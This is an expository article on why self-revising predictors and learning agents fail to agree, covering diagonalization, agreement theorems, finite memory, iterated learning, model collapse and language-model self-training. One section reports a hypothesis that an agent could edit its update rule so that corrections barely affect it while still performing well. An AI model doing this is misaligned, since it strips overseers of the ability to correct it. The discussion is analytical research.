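Another predictor, B, can forecast this sequence perfectly by running the same program and announcing each digit before the program prints it. A and B read the same record, yet their forecasts differ by at least 1/2 every day. The merging theorems don't rule this out, because A gives the first n digits a probability of at most 2⁻ⁿ and therefore the whole sequence probability zero.

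A can't avoid this result by revising itself. If A's code determines when A replaces its predictor and with what, then A's whole chain of successors is a single computable predictor. The same three steps therefore produce a sequence that contradicts each successor's predictions for as long as that successor is in use.

### Why strong predictors must be long

In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg uses diagonalization to show that a powerful predictor can't be simple. He considers predictors that name the next digit instead of giving a probability, and allows them unlimited time and data. A predictor learns a sequence if, after some point, it always names the right digit.

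Suppose the shortest program for a predictor A has K bits, and the instructions for generating a sequence that contradicts its every prediction take another c bits. That sequence then has a program of at most K + c bits. If A can learn every sequence that has a program of n bits or fewer, this sequence can't be one of them, so K + c must be greater than n. Because c is small, a predictor that learns every sequence with a program of up to a million bits must itself be almost a million bits long.

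A short predictor can still learn some very complex sequences. For example, one that always predicts 0 learns any sequence of a million random digits followed by endless 0s. A predictor needs to be long only if it must learn every sequence up to a given complexity.

Legg also shows that predictors of about the minimum length exist. One such predictor runs all programs of up to n bits in parallel and copies a program that has matched the record so far. Some programs will get stuck and print nothing more, so the predictor needs a way to stop waiting for them. Legg builds into it the number of programs that print forever, which takes about n bits to write down and which no general method can calculate.

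Legg's theorem also limits self-revision, although this argument is not in his paper. Suppose A rewrites itself repeatedly without using any new observations. A's original program and the number k are enough to reconstruct its k-th successor, so that successor's shortest program exceeds A's by at most the bits needed to write k, plus a constant. A million revisions add only about 30 bits. By Legg's theorem, self-revision alone therefore can't turn A into a predictor that learns all sequences much more complex than its original code. The extra bits would have to come from observations, its designers or another agent.

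Suppose agent A starts as a 1,000-bit program, and B is Legg's predictor, which can learn to predict any sequence generated by a program of up to a million bits. The sequence that contradicts every prediction by A and its later versions has a program only slightly longer than 1,000 bits, so B learns to predict it. From then on, A and B make opposite predictions every day, however often A rewrites itself.

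An agent that rewrites itself only on the basis of a proof is also limited in what it can prove about predictors. Legg proves that for any consistent axioms able to express such claims, there is a limit on n beyond which they can't prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences up to n bits, even though such predictors exist. If they could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found such a proof, then print the predictor. That program would need only a fixed number of bits plus about log₂ n bits to specify n, but the predictor it printed must have almost n bits, which is a contradiction for large n. Legg estimates that the limit is around n = 1,000 for reasonable axioms and programming languages. An agent could still install a stronger predictor for some other reason, but not because it had proved that the predictor was that strong.

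### Predictors with different amounts of time

Sequences that require a long predictor are extremely slow to compute. Legg shows that one fixed, short predictor can learn every sequence for which some program prints the n-th digit within 2ⁿ steps for all large enough n. After seeing n digits, the predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps and uses one that matches those digits to predict the next.

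This takes too long. On day 50 there are about 2⁵¹ programs to run for 2⁵¹ steps each, or about 5 × 10³⁰ steps in total. A computer performing a billion billion steps per second would need about 160,000 years.

Diagonalization works just as well when computing time is limited, because reversing a digit takes almost no time. Suppose agent A may compute for one second a day and agent B for slightly longer, so that B can run A on each day's record and find which digit A considers less likely. Suppose B starts by giving probability 1/2 to the sequence that always contradicts A, and divides the other 1/2 among sequences according to A's forecasts. If the sequence does always contradict A, then after ten days B gives the next digit a probability of over 0.999, while A still gives it at most 1/2. On any other sequence, B's forecasts become the same as A's after the first digit that breaks the pattern.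 B's total loss therefore exceeds A's by at most one bit on any sequence.

If A later gets as much time as B, it can install B's method and the two will agree. But both will then wrongly predict another sequence, which an agent with still more time could predict correctly. The logical inductors of unequal strength kept disagreeing about each new sentence for a similar reason.

The weather is unlikely to contradict A by design, since it would have to depend on A's code. A human or program competing with A could do so. In matching pennies, for instance, an opponent that can run A's code in time will win every round unless A randomizes.

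### Disagreements about calculation

Two agents with limited computing power can disagree because at least one of them has miscalculated. The economist Robin Hanson calls an agent a Bayesian wannabe if it tries to follow Bayes' rule but can't carry out all the necessary calculations. His doctoral thesis, *Four Puzzles in Information and Politics*, and his paper *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?* (2003) extend Aumann's agreement theorem to such agents.

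A simplified version of his argument applies to the storm example. Suppose A and B have the same prior, and it is common knowledge that A gives flooding a probability of 0.7 while B gives it 0.5. Let x be the probability that a perfect Bayesian would assign to flooding from their common knowledge alone. If each agent had calculated correctly, its probabilities would average x over the situations that common knowledge leaves open, as in Aumann's proof. A's average error is therefore 0.7 − x and B's is 0.5 − x, so the two differ by 0.2 whatever x is.

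Each agent would correct any average error it knew about in its own forecasts. A must therefore think that B's forecasts are 0.2 too low on average, and B must think that A's are 0.2 too high. They can't both be right, but their private instrument readings can't resolve the disagreement, because x depends only on their shared prior and common knowledge. Hanson compares this to two agents who always use different values for the same constant, each fully aware of the other's method. He concludes that such disagreements are about priors or computation, not information.

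If agents have the same priors, self-revision could resolve their disagreement by producing a successor with enough computing power to work out x.

### How much talking and computing agreement takes

Hanson's result doesn't give two agents a procedure for reaching agreement. Scott Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, studies the simplest one, in which two agents with a common prior take turns announcing their current probabilities. He proves that they agree to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after at most 1/(δε²) messages:

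| Agreement within | With probability at least | Messages needed, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 64 |
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 1,000,000 |

The amount of evidence each agent holds doesn't affect these numbers. The proof uses the square of each agent's latest forecast, averaged over every situation that the shared prior allows. When B hears A's forecast and updates, this average is higher for B's new forecast than for A's by exactly the average squared gap between the two forecasts. If the gap is greater than ε with probability at least δ, the average rises by more than δε². It can never exceed 1, so this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

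Instead of sending exact probabilities, the agents can simply report whether their probabilities are "high", "medium" or "low" compared with what a listener without private evidence would expect. This takes at most a constant factor more messages.

In these conversations, unlike in human arguments, an agent has no reason to expect the other to compromise. Suppose B gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and A, after hearing this, announces 90%. According to Aaronson, A should then expect B's next forecast to be 90% on average, though it might be 85% or 95% depending on what else B knows.

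Agreement can still be slow. Aaronson constructs a case that requires almost 1/ε² messages, because each announcement resolves one disagreement and creates another. A's first forecast reveals a digit that only A had seen. B combines it with a digit that only B has seen, and B's new forecast reveals that digit to A. Another procedure, in which each agent sends a batch of deliberately noisy digits, produces agreement in the same case after two messages.

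Working out what to say takes much more computation. Aaronson assumes that each agent can work out the answer for any fully specified situation, and can draw random situations consistent with its own evidence or with evidence the other might have. A draws situations that B might be in, then situations that B would think A might be in, and so on, for as many levels as there are messages. Both agents add a little random noise to their announcements, because otherwise a tiny calculation error could push a forecast across a threshold and change the message.

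With this method, an observer who knew all the evidence could hardly distinguish the agents' conversation from one between perfect Bayesians. The amount of computing doesn't grow with the amount of evidence, but it is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶). The agents can agree within 1/2 with a probability of 1/2 in fewer than 16 messages, but they would have to draw or evaluate more than 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴ situations. Aaronson expects better methods to reduce this number.

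*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) extends these results to forecasts of several quantities at once. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that agents that announce the action they currently think best may have to exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree, even on problems that a different procedure would solve with few. This is consistent with Aaronson's bound, because two agents can agree on a probability to within 0.01 and still prefer different actions when the actions are almost equally good.

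Agreement does not guarantee that the forecast is accurate. The probability of agreement is also calculated from the agents' shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, agreement may take much longer than either agent expected. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open questions when agents can agree with little computation and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

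Aaronson first conjectured that the cost of communication could explain why honest, rational people disagree. His results persuaded him that the real problem was the assumption of a common prior. He doubts that mathematics can supply one, partly because a prior based on program length depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. His message bound assumes a common prior, so it doesn't apply to A and B if they start from different priors.

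### Learning with a fixed number of memory states

An agent that keeps its whole record needs more and more memory. In *Learning with Finite Memory* (1970), Martin Hellman and Thomas Cover determined how well an agent can do if its memory has only m possible states. After each observation, the agent updates its state, possibly with some randomness, and then guesses from that state alone.

Suppose A knows that a coin's chance of heads is either 0.6 or 0.4, and considers the two equally likely. With unlimited memory, A would eventually become almost certain which is right. With m states, the lowest possible long-run probability of guessing wrong is

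1/(1 + 1.5^(m − 1))

| Memory states | Lowest long-run error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.165 |
| 10 | 0.025 |
| 13 | 0.008 |

With two states, A can do no better than remember the last toss and guess that the coin favours that side. With five states, A could keep a counter that goes up by one after heads and down by one after tails, but never above 5 or below 1. If A guesses 0.6 when the counter is high and 0.4 when it is low, it will be wrong 27.5% of the time, because a short run of misleading tosses is enough to change its guess.

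A can reduce its error by making the two end states hard to leave. When the counter is at 5, A ignores each tails with probability 0.99, and when the counter is at 1, it ignores each heads with the same probability. A's error falls to 16.7%, and it approaches a limit of 16.5% as A makes the end states even harder to leave.

The limit comes from how much A can learn from a change of state. Each state has a ratio, which is how often A is in it when the coin's chance of heads is 0.6 divided by how often A is in it when the chance is 0.4. If the states are ordered by this ratio, then over a long period A must cross the boundary between any two neighbouring states equally often in each direction. Each toss is at most 1.5 times as likely under one hypothesis as under the other, so the ratios on either side of the boundary can differ by a factor of at most 1.5², or 2.25. The highest and lowest ratios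 among m states therefore differ by a factor of at most 2.25^(m − 1). A does best by dividing this factor equally between the two hypotheses, which gives odds of 1.5^(m − 1) to 1 that its guess is right.

Accuracy and agreement between two agents can conflict. Suppose A and B watch the same coin flips, each with a five-state counter. If the counters start at different values, the difference never grows, and it shrinks whenever one counter is stuck at an end while the other moves. The counters eventually meet, and A and B then agree forever, although both are wrong 27.5% of the time.

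If the agents use the better machine with end states that are very hard to leave, and each decides at random when to leave them, their errors are almost independent. They then disagree about 28% of the time (2 × 0.165 × 0.835), and this rate never falls. They could avoid this by sharing their random numbers as well as their record.

The limit also applies to an agent that rewrites itself, provided we count its current program as part of its memory state. If A's code, data and any internal clock can together be in only m configurations, A and its successors form a single m-state machine, so no sequence of revisions within that memory can do better than the formula allows.

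With only 20 bits, A has about a million states, so the limit is negligible for this coin. It matters more when the evidence is weak or A has to divide its memory among many questions. For instance, if the two possible chances were 0.501 and 0.499, an agent with 100 states would still be wrong at least 40% of the time.

### Reading the same record differently

In *Bounded Memory and Biases in Information Processing* (2014), Andrea Wilson applies this kind of model to human judgment. A person receives a series of signals that has a fixed chance of ending after each one, and chooses between two actions when it ends. Wilson works out the best way to use a limited number of memory states and shows that it can produce confirmation bias and belief polarization. People who use their limited memory as well as possible can therefore still interpret the same signals differently.

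The five-state machine with sticky ends shows how this can happen. Suppose A's counter is at 4, B's is at 2, and both see heads, tails, tails, heads. After the first toss A reaches 5, where it will probably ignore both tails. B goes to 3, back to 2 and then to 1, where it will probably ignore the final head. If so, A ends up more confident that the coin favours heads, and B more confident that it favours tails. With unlimited memory, neither would have changed its opinion, because the two heads and two tails cancel out.

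An agent can also lose information because of the rule it uses to revise its beliefs, even if it has plenty of memory. The philosopher Kevin Kelly studied this problem in *Iterated Belief Revision, Reliability, and Inductive Amnesia* (1999). Many proposed rules rank possible histories by plausibility and are designed to change the ranking as little as possible when new information arrives. One such rule moves the most plausible history that fits the new information to the top and leaves the others in order.

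Suppose A ranks the possible weather on Monday and Tuesday, from most to least plausible, as dry–dry, rain–dry, dry–rain, rain–rain. A learns that it rained on Monday and moves rain–dry to the top. Then A learns that it also rained on Tuesday. The highest-ranked history with rain on Tuesday is dry–rain, so A moves that to the top and now believes Monday was dry.

Kelly shows that under some belief-revision rules that require very small changes in belief, an agent can learn to predict the future only if it forgets the past. He calls this inductive amnesia. Such rules can therefore prevent an agent from reaching a truth that its own observations would have revealed.

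Two agents can use the same rule and the same record and still disagree about the past. Suppose B's ranking is the same as A's except that rain–rain comes before dry–rain. After both reports, B correctly believes that it rained on both days, so the agents disagree about Monday because of their original ranking of the two least plausible histories. If they instead move every history that fits the news above every history that doesn't, keeping the order within each group, both will remember Monday's rain, though this changes the ranking more.

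### Choosing successors with small errors

Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent's successors will act as well as the original, assuming that the agent optimizes perfectly. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, by Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak, examines what happens when it doesn't. The agent receives utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and it discounts utility by a factor of γ for each step of delay. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted utility it can expect is at most 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10.

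Suppose the agent's initial choices are within ε = 0.01 of the best expected total. It may accept a successor that will do badly later, because it discounts the later loss. By step t, the expected future loss can be as large as

min(ε/γ^(t − 1), 1/(1 − γ))

The loss at step t is valued from that step onwards, without discounting it back to the beginning:

| Step | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
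| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

For example, the agent could install a successor that behaves perfectly for 66 steps and then earns nothing forever. Discounted to the first step, a loss of 10 at step 67 is 0.9⁶⁶ × 10, or just under 0.01, which is within the agent's tolerance.

Rare events create the same problem. In an example adapted from the paper, an observation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at the first step, and a proposed successor would earn nothing after seeing it. The successor would lose 9 if the observation occurred, but the expected loss is only 0.009, so the agent could accept this successor and later lose nearly everything.

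An agent that optimizes perfectly but has a slightly wrong belief is safer. Suppose its probability for any possible set of next observations is never more than 0.01 from the correct value. Tětek and colleagues prove that its loss is at most

2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) ≈ 1.65

at every step, whether or not it can modify itself. Judged by its own belief, each successor it accepts is as good as possible, so self-modification doesn't make the loss grow.

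Both results measure lost value, not the distance between beliefs. Because the model keeps the agent's belief fixed, self-modification cannot make a wrong belief better or worse. Two agents could lose the same small amount of value while permanently holding different wrong beliefs.

A similar tolerance could move beliefs apart if the agent rewrote its forecasts too. Announcing q instead of p adds (q − p)² to the expected Brier penalty, so an agent that accepts any successor within 0.01 of the best expected penalty can move its forecast by up to 0.1 per revision. It then uses the new probability to judge the next revision. Starting from 0.62, A could reach 1 in four revisions, while B could go from 0.38 to 0. Both could instead reach 0.5 in two revisions.

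If A always judged candidates by its original probability of 0.62, its forecast would stay between 0.52 and 0.72. A small tolerance is much more dangerous when the agent's standards change along with its forecasts.

### Self-edits that destroy the ability to learn

In 2025, Charles Wang and colleagues identified a conflict between changes that improve an agent's performance now and its ability to learn later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2026) summarizes the result: an agent remains guaranteed to learn from data produced by any process only if the capacity of the whole family of models its self-edits could reach has a fixed limit. Capacity is roughly how many different patterns a family of models can fit.

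A standard calculation for a finite family of models shows why capacity matters. Suppose the family contains N models, one of which is always right, and A sees m independent examples. With a probability of at least 99%, every model that fits all the examples will be wrong on at most a fraction

(ln N + ln 100)/m

of new cases. With about a million models (2²⁰) and 1,000 examples, this is 1.8%. But if A doubles the size of its family whenever it sees an example, ln N grows by about 0.69 each time. The fraction then never falls below 0.69, however many examples A sees, so the guarantee is worse than guessing.

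In the extreme case, A edits itself into a lookup table with room for every day's weather. The table can fit any record perfectly, but the record doesn't determine its entry for tomorrow. If B does the same, A and B can agree on every past day and make opposite forecasts for the next one.

An agent with unlimited capacity can still learn. Solomonoff's mixture learns even though it covers every computable process, and an agent that keeps adding hypotheses can learn if it gives each new one a small enough share of the probability. But in both cases the error bound depends on which process is the true one, so no single bound holds for every process.

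Wang and colleagues also suggest that an agent could edit its update rule until corrections hardly affect it, while still performing well on its main task. They present this as a hypothesis about future systems, supported by a small synthetic study. Such an edit can prevent agreement even between agents that start with the same prior and read the same record.

Suppose two agents, A and B, both use Laplace's rule to forecast the chance of heads for a coin that comes up heads 90% of the time. A changes its rule so that the first toss counts as half a toss, the second as a quarter, the third as an eighth, and so on. However many tosses A sees, they add up to at most one full toss, so its forecast can never rise above 2/3. B counts every toss fully, and its forecast approaches 0.9.

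## Simulations and experiments with repeatedly rebuilt predictors

Suppose A runs short of memory and deletes its weather records whenever it installs a successor. The successor has to form its beliefs solely from a sample of simulated weather that the old version generated. Cognitive scientists call this arrangement iterated learning and use it to study how languages change when each generation learns from the speech of the previous one.

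### Chains of Bayesian learners

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analyse chains of learners with the same prior. Each learner applies Bayes' rule to the data from its predecessor, picks one hypothesis at random according to the resulting probabilities, and generates data from that hypothesis for the next learner. They prove that, further along the chain, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability, whatever data the first learner saw.

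To see why, suppose a learner holds each hypothesis with its prior probability. The data it generates have the probabilities that the prior predicts. Averaged over such data, Bayes' rule gives back the prior, so the next learner also holds each hypothesis with its prior probability, which makes the prior a fixed point. A chain with finitely many hypotheses approaches the prior from any start if it can get from every hypothesis to every other and doesn't cycle between them on a fixed schedule. The theorem fails if, for example, neither of two hypotheses ever generates data that fit the other, because whichever one the first learner adopts will last forever.

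We can work out the speed for a coin. Each learner has the Beta(1,1) prior from the earlier coin example, sees ten tosses and picks a chance of heads. If its predecessor picked θ, the learner expects to see 10θ heads, so its own pick averages

(1 + 10θ)/12

The distance between this average and 1/2 is 10/12 of the distance between θ and 1/2. After ten generations, (10/12)¹⁰, or about 16%, of the starting belief's influence remains. If B's learners all have the Beta(9,1) prior instead, they keep only 10/20 each time, and about 0.1% remains after ten generations. Suppose both chains begin with tosses of the same real coin, which lands heads 20% of the time:

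| Generation | Average pick in A's chain | Average pick in B's chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the real coin) | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.49 | 0.90 |

A and B began with the same evidence, and each chain has replaced it with its own prior. Passing on more data only delays this. With 1,000 tosses per generation, the real coin's influence on A's chain would take about 350 generations to fall by half. If every learner also saw all the original tosses and new tosses of the same coin, the priors would lose their influence instead, as in the merging theorems.

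Only the averages and the spread around them settle. The 100th learner in A's chain is about equally likely to pick any probability between 0 and 1, and the 101st will usually pick a different one.

The outcome changes if learners choose the most probable hypothesis instead of picking at random. Griffiths and Kalish work through a case with two languages, which differ in the objects that prompt a speaker to say "Gavagai!". Suppose the languages agree on half the objects, speakers make a mistake 5% of the time, and each learner sees one object with one response. When the example doesn't distinguish the languages, a learner falls back on the one its prior favours. Their formulas give these long-run shares:

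| Prior probability of language 1 | Learners pick at random | Learners choose the most probable |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40% | 4.5% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 95.5% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 95.5% |

When learners choose the most probable language, those with priors of 0.6 and 0.9 end up agreeing, but those with priors of 0.4 and 0.6 disagree almost completely. A program could magnify a slight initial preference in the same way if it installs whichever predictor currently looks best, then discards the other candidates and its records.

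When learners with different priors share a chain, they don't influence it equally. *When extremists win* reports three simulation studies in which the learners with the most extreme biases distorted the behaviour of the whole chain. The coin example shows one way this can happen. If each learner is equally likely to have A's prior or B's, the long-run average pick is 0.80, which is higher than 0.70, the midpoint of the two priors' averages. B's prior has more influence because it carries as much weight as ten tosses, while A's carries as much as two.

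### Chains of people

Psychologists have tested the prediction on people. In one experiment, 288 undergraduates formed 32 chains of nine. On each trial, a student saw a horizontal bar and guessed the height of a matching vertical bar. After 50 training trials that showed the correct height, the student made 50 guesses without feedback. The next student in the chain then trained on those guesses as if they were correct.

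In eight of the 32 chains, the first student saw pairs in which longer bars went with taller ones. In the other three groups of eight, longer bars went with shorter ones, the relationship was U-shaped, or the pairs were random. By the end, 28 chains had settled on "longer means taller", usually within a few generations. Three had settled on "longer means shorter", and one hadn't settled. Earlier experiments had already suggested that people expect longer to mean taller, so most chains ended where the theorem predicts. They agreed because the students had similar expectations, so their agreement provides no evidence about the relationship the first student saw.

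In *The Wisdom of Individuals*, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish made each person a whole chain by using their answers to generate the questions they saw next. One task was to predict a film's total box-office takings from its takings so far. This design is closer to self-revision than a chain of different people, although nobody chose a new method of predicting.

In experiments on rhythm, learners with different priors converged on partly different results. Jacoby, Polak and colleagues (2024), in *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music*, had listeners in 39 groups across 15 countries reproduce random rhythms, then used each reproduction as the next rhythm to copy. The results clustered around rhythms with intervals in small whole-number ratios, such as 1:1:2, but the importance of particular ratios varied between groups and often reflected local music. *Integer Ratio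 Priors on Musical Rhythm Revealed Cross-culturally by Iterated Reproduction* likewise found different priors in members of a native Amazonian society and people in the United States, with peaks at whole-number ratios in both. It suggests that these priors may simply reflect the rhythms listeners have heard. If so, the groups' agreement and disagreement could both come from experience before the experiment.

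Weak biases can also have large effects in chains of human learners. *Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* describes two experiments in which adults learned an artificial language from one another. The first learner's version contained unpredictable variation. This variation gradually disappeared in later versions, although each learner had only a weak bias against it.

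### A simulation of reflective equilibrium

An agent can also revise itself by comparing its general principles with its judgments about particular cases and changing one or the other until they no longer conflict, a method philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023) simulate agents that do this independently and count how many different positions they reach.

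A case in the simulation is a string of yes-or-no features, such as YYYN. An agent's rule has a central case and a tolerance, the largest share of features in which another case can differ from the central case and still fall under the rule. Some cases come with an intuition that the agent should accept or reject them. The agent considers cases one at a time and follows its rule unless the rule conflicts with an intuition. When they conflict, it changes the central case or the tolerance, drops the intuition, or postpones the case. It never reopens a verdict, and a postponed case comes up again without its intuition. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's design therefore guarantees that every agent settles.

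Even identical agents can come to disagree after their first conflict between rule and intuition. In one of the paper's examples, an agent's rule accepts whatever differs from its centre, YYYN, in at most one of four places. The agent then meets NYYY, which differs in two places but which its intuition tells it to accept. It can do so by moving the centre to either NYYN or YYYY. Suppose A picks the first at random and B picks the second, and both then meet YYNY, about which neither has an intuition. A rejects it because it differs from A's new centre in three places, B accepts it because it differs from B's in only one, and neither will ever reconsider its decision.

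Baumgaertner and Lassiter ran the simulation with groups of ten agents. When the agents started from different rules, they ended with nearly ten different equilibria on average. Starting from a common rule greatly increased agreement, but agreement still fell as the agents had intuitions about more of the cases. Groups agreed most when their members also shared a strategy for resolving conflicts, a ranking of features by importance, the number of intuitions and the order of cases, though even then they didn't always agree. Agents that mainly changed their tolerance agreed more often than those that mainly moved the centre, partly because they had fewer equilibria to choose from.

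More shared weather records usually bring the forecasts of Bayesian learners such as A and B closer. In the simulation, however, each additional shared intuition may create a conflict that the agents repair differently. A Bayesian learner gives weight to many hypotheses and can return to one that had seemed less likely, whereas these agents keep a single rule and treat all their earlier verdicts as final. Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents that shared their rules and verdicts would agree more quickly, but their model does not include communication.

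### Language models that train on their own conclusions

In *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, Betz and Richardson (2022) tested an automated version of reflective equilibrium using small language models, which are programs that learn from a large body of text to predict what comes next. They simulated a society of authors who wrote arguments in an artificial language about the order of a set of items. Each author's beliefs were consistent, but the models trained on their texts could acquire inconsistent ones.

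The models' confidence in a sentence roughly matched the share of authors who believed it, and majority beliefs can contradict each other. Suppose one author ranks three items a, b, c, another ranks them b, c, a, and a third ranks them c, a, b. Two of the three put a before b, two put b before c, and two put c before a. A model that follows the majority on each question therefore ends up with three beliefs that cannot all be true.

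Betz and Richardson then had each model train on its own output. At every step, they prompted the model with a few sentences it tended to believe, had it write out what followed from them, and trained it on the resulting texts. This substantially reduced the inconsistencies. The models' beliefs changed less with each step and eventually moved no further from where they had started. Models that started out more consistent moved less.

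This result concerns the stability of each model, not agreement between models. A model can break the circle in the example by giving up any one of the three majority judgments, and each choice leaves a different consistent order. Two models could therefore both repair their beliefs perfectly and still disagree about which item comes first. Betz and Richardson caution that their artificial language is extremely simple, and they leave open whether large models trained on natural language could improve themselves in this way.

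### Language models that answer the same question repeatedly

A language model's forecasts also depend on the text it has just produced. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked a model the same multiple-choice question many times in one sequence, so that each answer could influence the next. They calculated the model's exact probability for every option at each step.

Kim and colleagues asked whether these probabilities form a martingale, meaning that the model's current probability equals the average of its later ones. Logical inductors approach a similar property, "no expected net update". If the probabilities form a martingale, their averages over many runs should be the same at every step. In their example with Llama-3.1-8B, the averages instead drifted over roughly the first five answers and then stabilized. They note that stable averages are necessary for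 a martingale but don't prove that the probabilities have become one.

They reduced the drift in two ways. One was to put a few "seed" answers in the prompt, which the model had given when asked the question normally. The other was to retrain the model so that its early probabilities matched its own later ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the percentages of correct answers on three sets of test questions were:

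| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask once, normally | 61.2 | 80.5 | 78.0 |
| Ask repeatedly, no seed answers | 46.0 | 62.6 | 50.0 |
| Ask repeatedly, five seed answers | 61.2 | 80.7 | 78.0 |
| Retrained model, five seed answers | 62.2 | 80.5 | 77.0 |

Without seed answers, repeated answering made the model much less accurate, even though its probabilities stabilized. Kim and colleagues say their method stabilizes a model's beliefs whether or not those beliefs are correct.

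The experiment tested a second model, OLMo-3-7B, but compared each model's probabilities only with its own earlier and later ones, so it measured stability within a model, as the 2022 experiment did. During repeated answering, the model's parameters stayed the same and only its input text changed.

Two copies of one program can end up disagreeing even if each copy's forecasts form a perfect martingale, meaning that the expected next forecast always equals the current one. Suppose A and B both use Laplace's rule to answer a yes-or-no question, and each counts its own past answers as data. Each first says yes with probability 1/2. After one yes, the probability of another is 2/3, and the expected next forecast is 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Both forecasts eventually settle, but each is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. On average the two copies end up 1/3 apart, although they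 started with the same prior and learned nothing about the world.

### Model collapse and the original data

The same feedback matters when developers train a new model on text or images that an older model produced. In 2023 and 2024, researchers reported that generative models rebuilt this way can lose the rarer features of the original data, a problem they named model collapse. Something similar happens without retraining when AI systems pass material back and forth. *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs* describes systems that alternate between words and pictures, and compares their drift to what happens when people pass material along a chain.

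A simple predictor shows how the loss occurs. The calculations in the rest of this subsection are elementary and don't come from a published source. Suppose each successor is built from 100 days simulated by its predecessor, and its probability for an event is the share of those days on which the event occurs. If hail has a 1% chance each day, 100 simulated days will contain none with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The successor then gives hail probability zero and never simulates any, so all later successors do the same. If two copies of the original program each build a successor, there is a 46% chance that exactly one of the successors loses hail. One then gives hail probability zero while the other doesn't, so absolute continuity fails.

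Even when an event is common, such as rain with a starting forecast of 50%, chance variation in each sample moves the forecast up or down until it eventually reaches 0 or 1 and stays there. Two such chains have an even chance of ending with one certain of rain and the other certain of no rain. If each successor used Laplace's rule instead of the raw share, none would reach 0 or 1, but the chain would settle into the rule's uniform prior, as in iterated learning.

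Keeping the original data prevents the collapse. Suppose half of the original 100 days were rainy, and every successor learns from those days together with 100 new simulated ones. However long the chain runs, its forecast typically stays within about 0.03 of 0.50. If each successor instead learns from the original days and all the simulated days since, the forecast settles at a value typically within 0.04 of 0.50. Each new batch has less influence as the pool grows, so the random errors no longer accumulate without limit.

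This preserves what the original data contained, but it doesn't correct them. Suppose that 70% of the days in A's original records are rainy and 30% of those in B's are, because the two programs covered different seasons. Both chains keep all their data. Each generation adds a new batch as large as the original, and some of the new days come from real weather that both can observe. By the time each pool contains 100 batches, the gap between their average forecasts is:

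| Real share of each new batch | Remaining gap (originally 0.40) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.40 |
| 1% | 0.38 |
| 10% | 0.26 |
| 50% | 0.05 |
| 100% | 0.004 |

Any fixed share of real weather eventually closes the gap, but a small share takes extremely long. With 1% real weather, the gap shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of batches raised to the power −0.01, so halving it would take about 10³⁰ batches. Progress is this slow because the predictor weights simulated days as heavily as real ones. If A and B labelled their simulated days and ignored them, even 1% would add up to a whole batch of real weather after 100 generations.

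### When separately trained networks agree

Two networks that never exchange output can still reach the same beliefs, perhaps because of their training data. In Betz and Richardson's experiment, a model's confidence in a belief rose and fell with the share of authors who held it, especially when few authors withheld judgment. If both networks learn from texts by the same authors, they should begin with similar beliefs, including any mistakes common among those authors.

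Shared errors help distinguish this explanation from accurate learning. Suppose A and B both answer a four-option question incorrectly. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the three wrong answers, they would choose the same one a third of the time. But if the texts they trained on contain a popular misconception, each model might pick that wrong answer 80% of the time and each of the others 10%. They would then choose the same wrong answer 66% of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01), even with no contact between them. Agreement on such questions is evidence about the texts, and it would be a mistake to count the models as two independent sources.

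Training the networks on different texts would be a better test, especially if the texts contained different misconceptions. Beliefs that persisted despite the change would be more likely to come from the world or from something the networks have in common, such as their design. The rhythm experiments made this kind of comparison with people, and the preference for small whole-number ratios persisted.

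### Who chooses the successor

In all these experiments, the researchers determined how one predictor replaced another. The learners in an iterated chain don't choose who learns from them. Baumgaertner and Lassiter's agents choose between repairs, but only from a fixed list and according to fixed dispositions. Betz and Richardson wrote the training loop for their models, and Kim and colleagues chose the quantity that retraining would reduce. None of the experiments let an agent compare candidate predictors by its own standards and install one that would then choose its own successor, and so on over many generations.

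An experiment on that question would need at least two agents with different priors and access to the same growing record. Each would be free to rewrite its predictor, including the test it uses to choose successors. The researchers would compare the agents' forecasts after every revision, both on questions that can be settled from the record and on questions that can't. They would also need a second pair with the same priors and record as the first but no ability to rewrite themselves. Without that pair, they couldn't tell whether rewriting had brought the forecasts together or the agents had simply learned from the same evidence.
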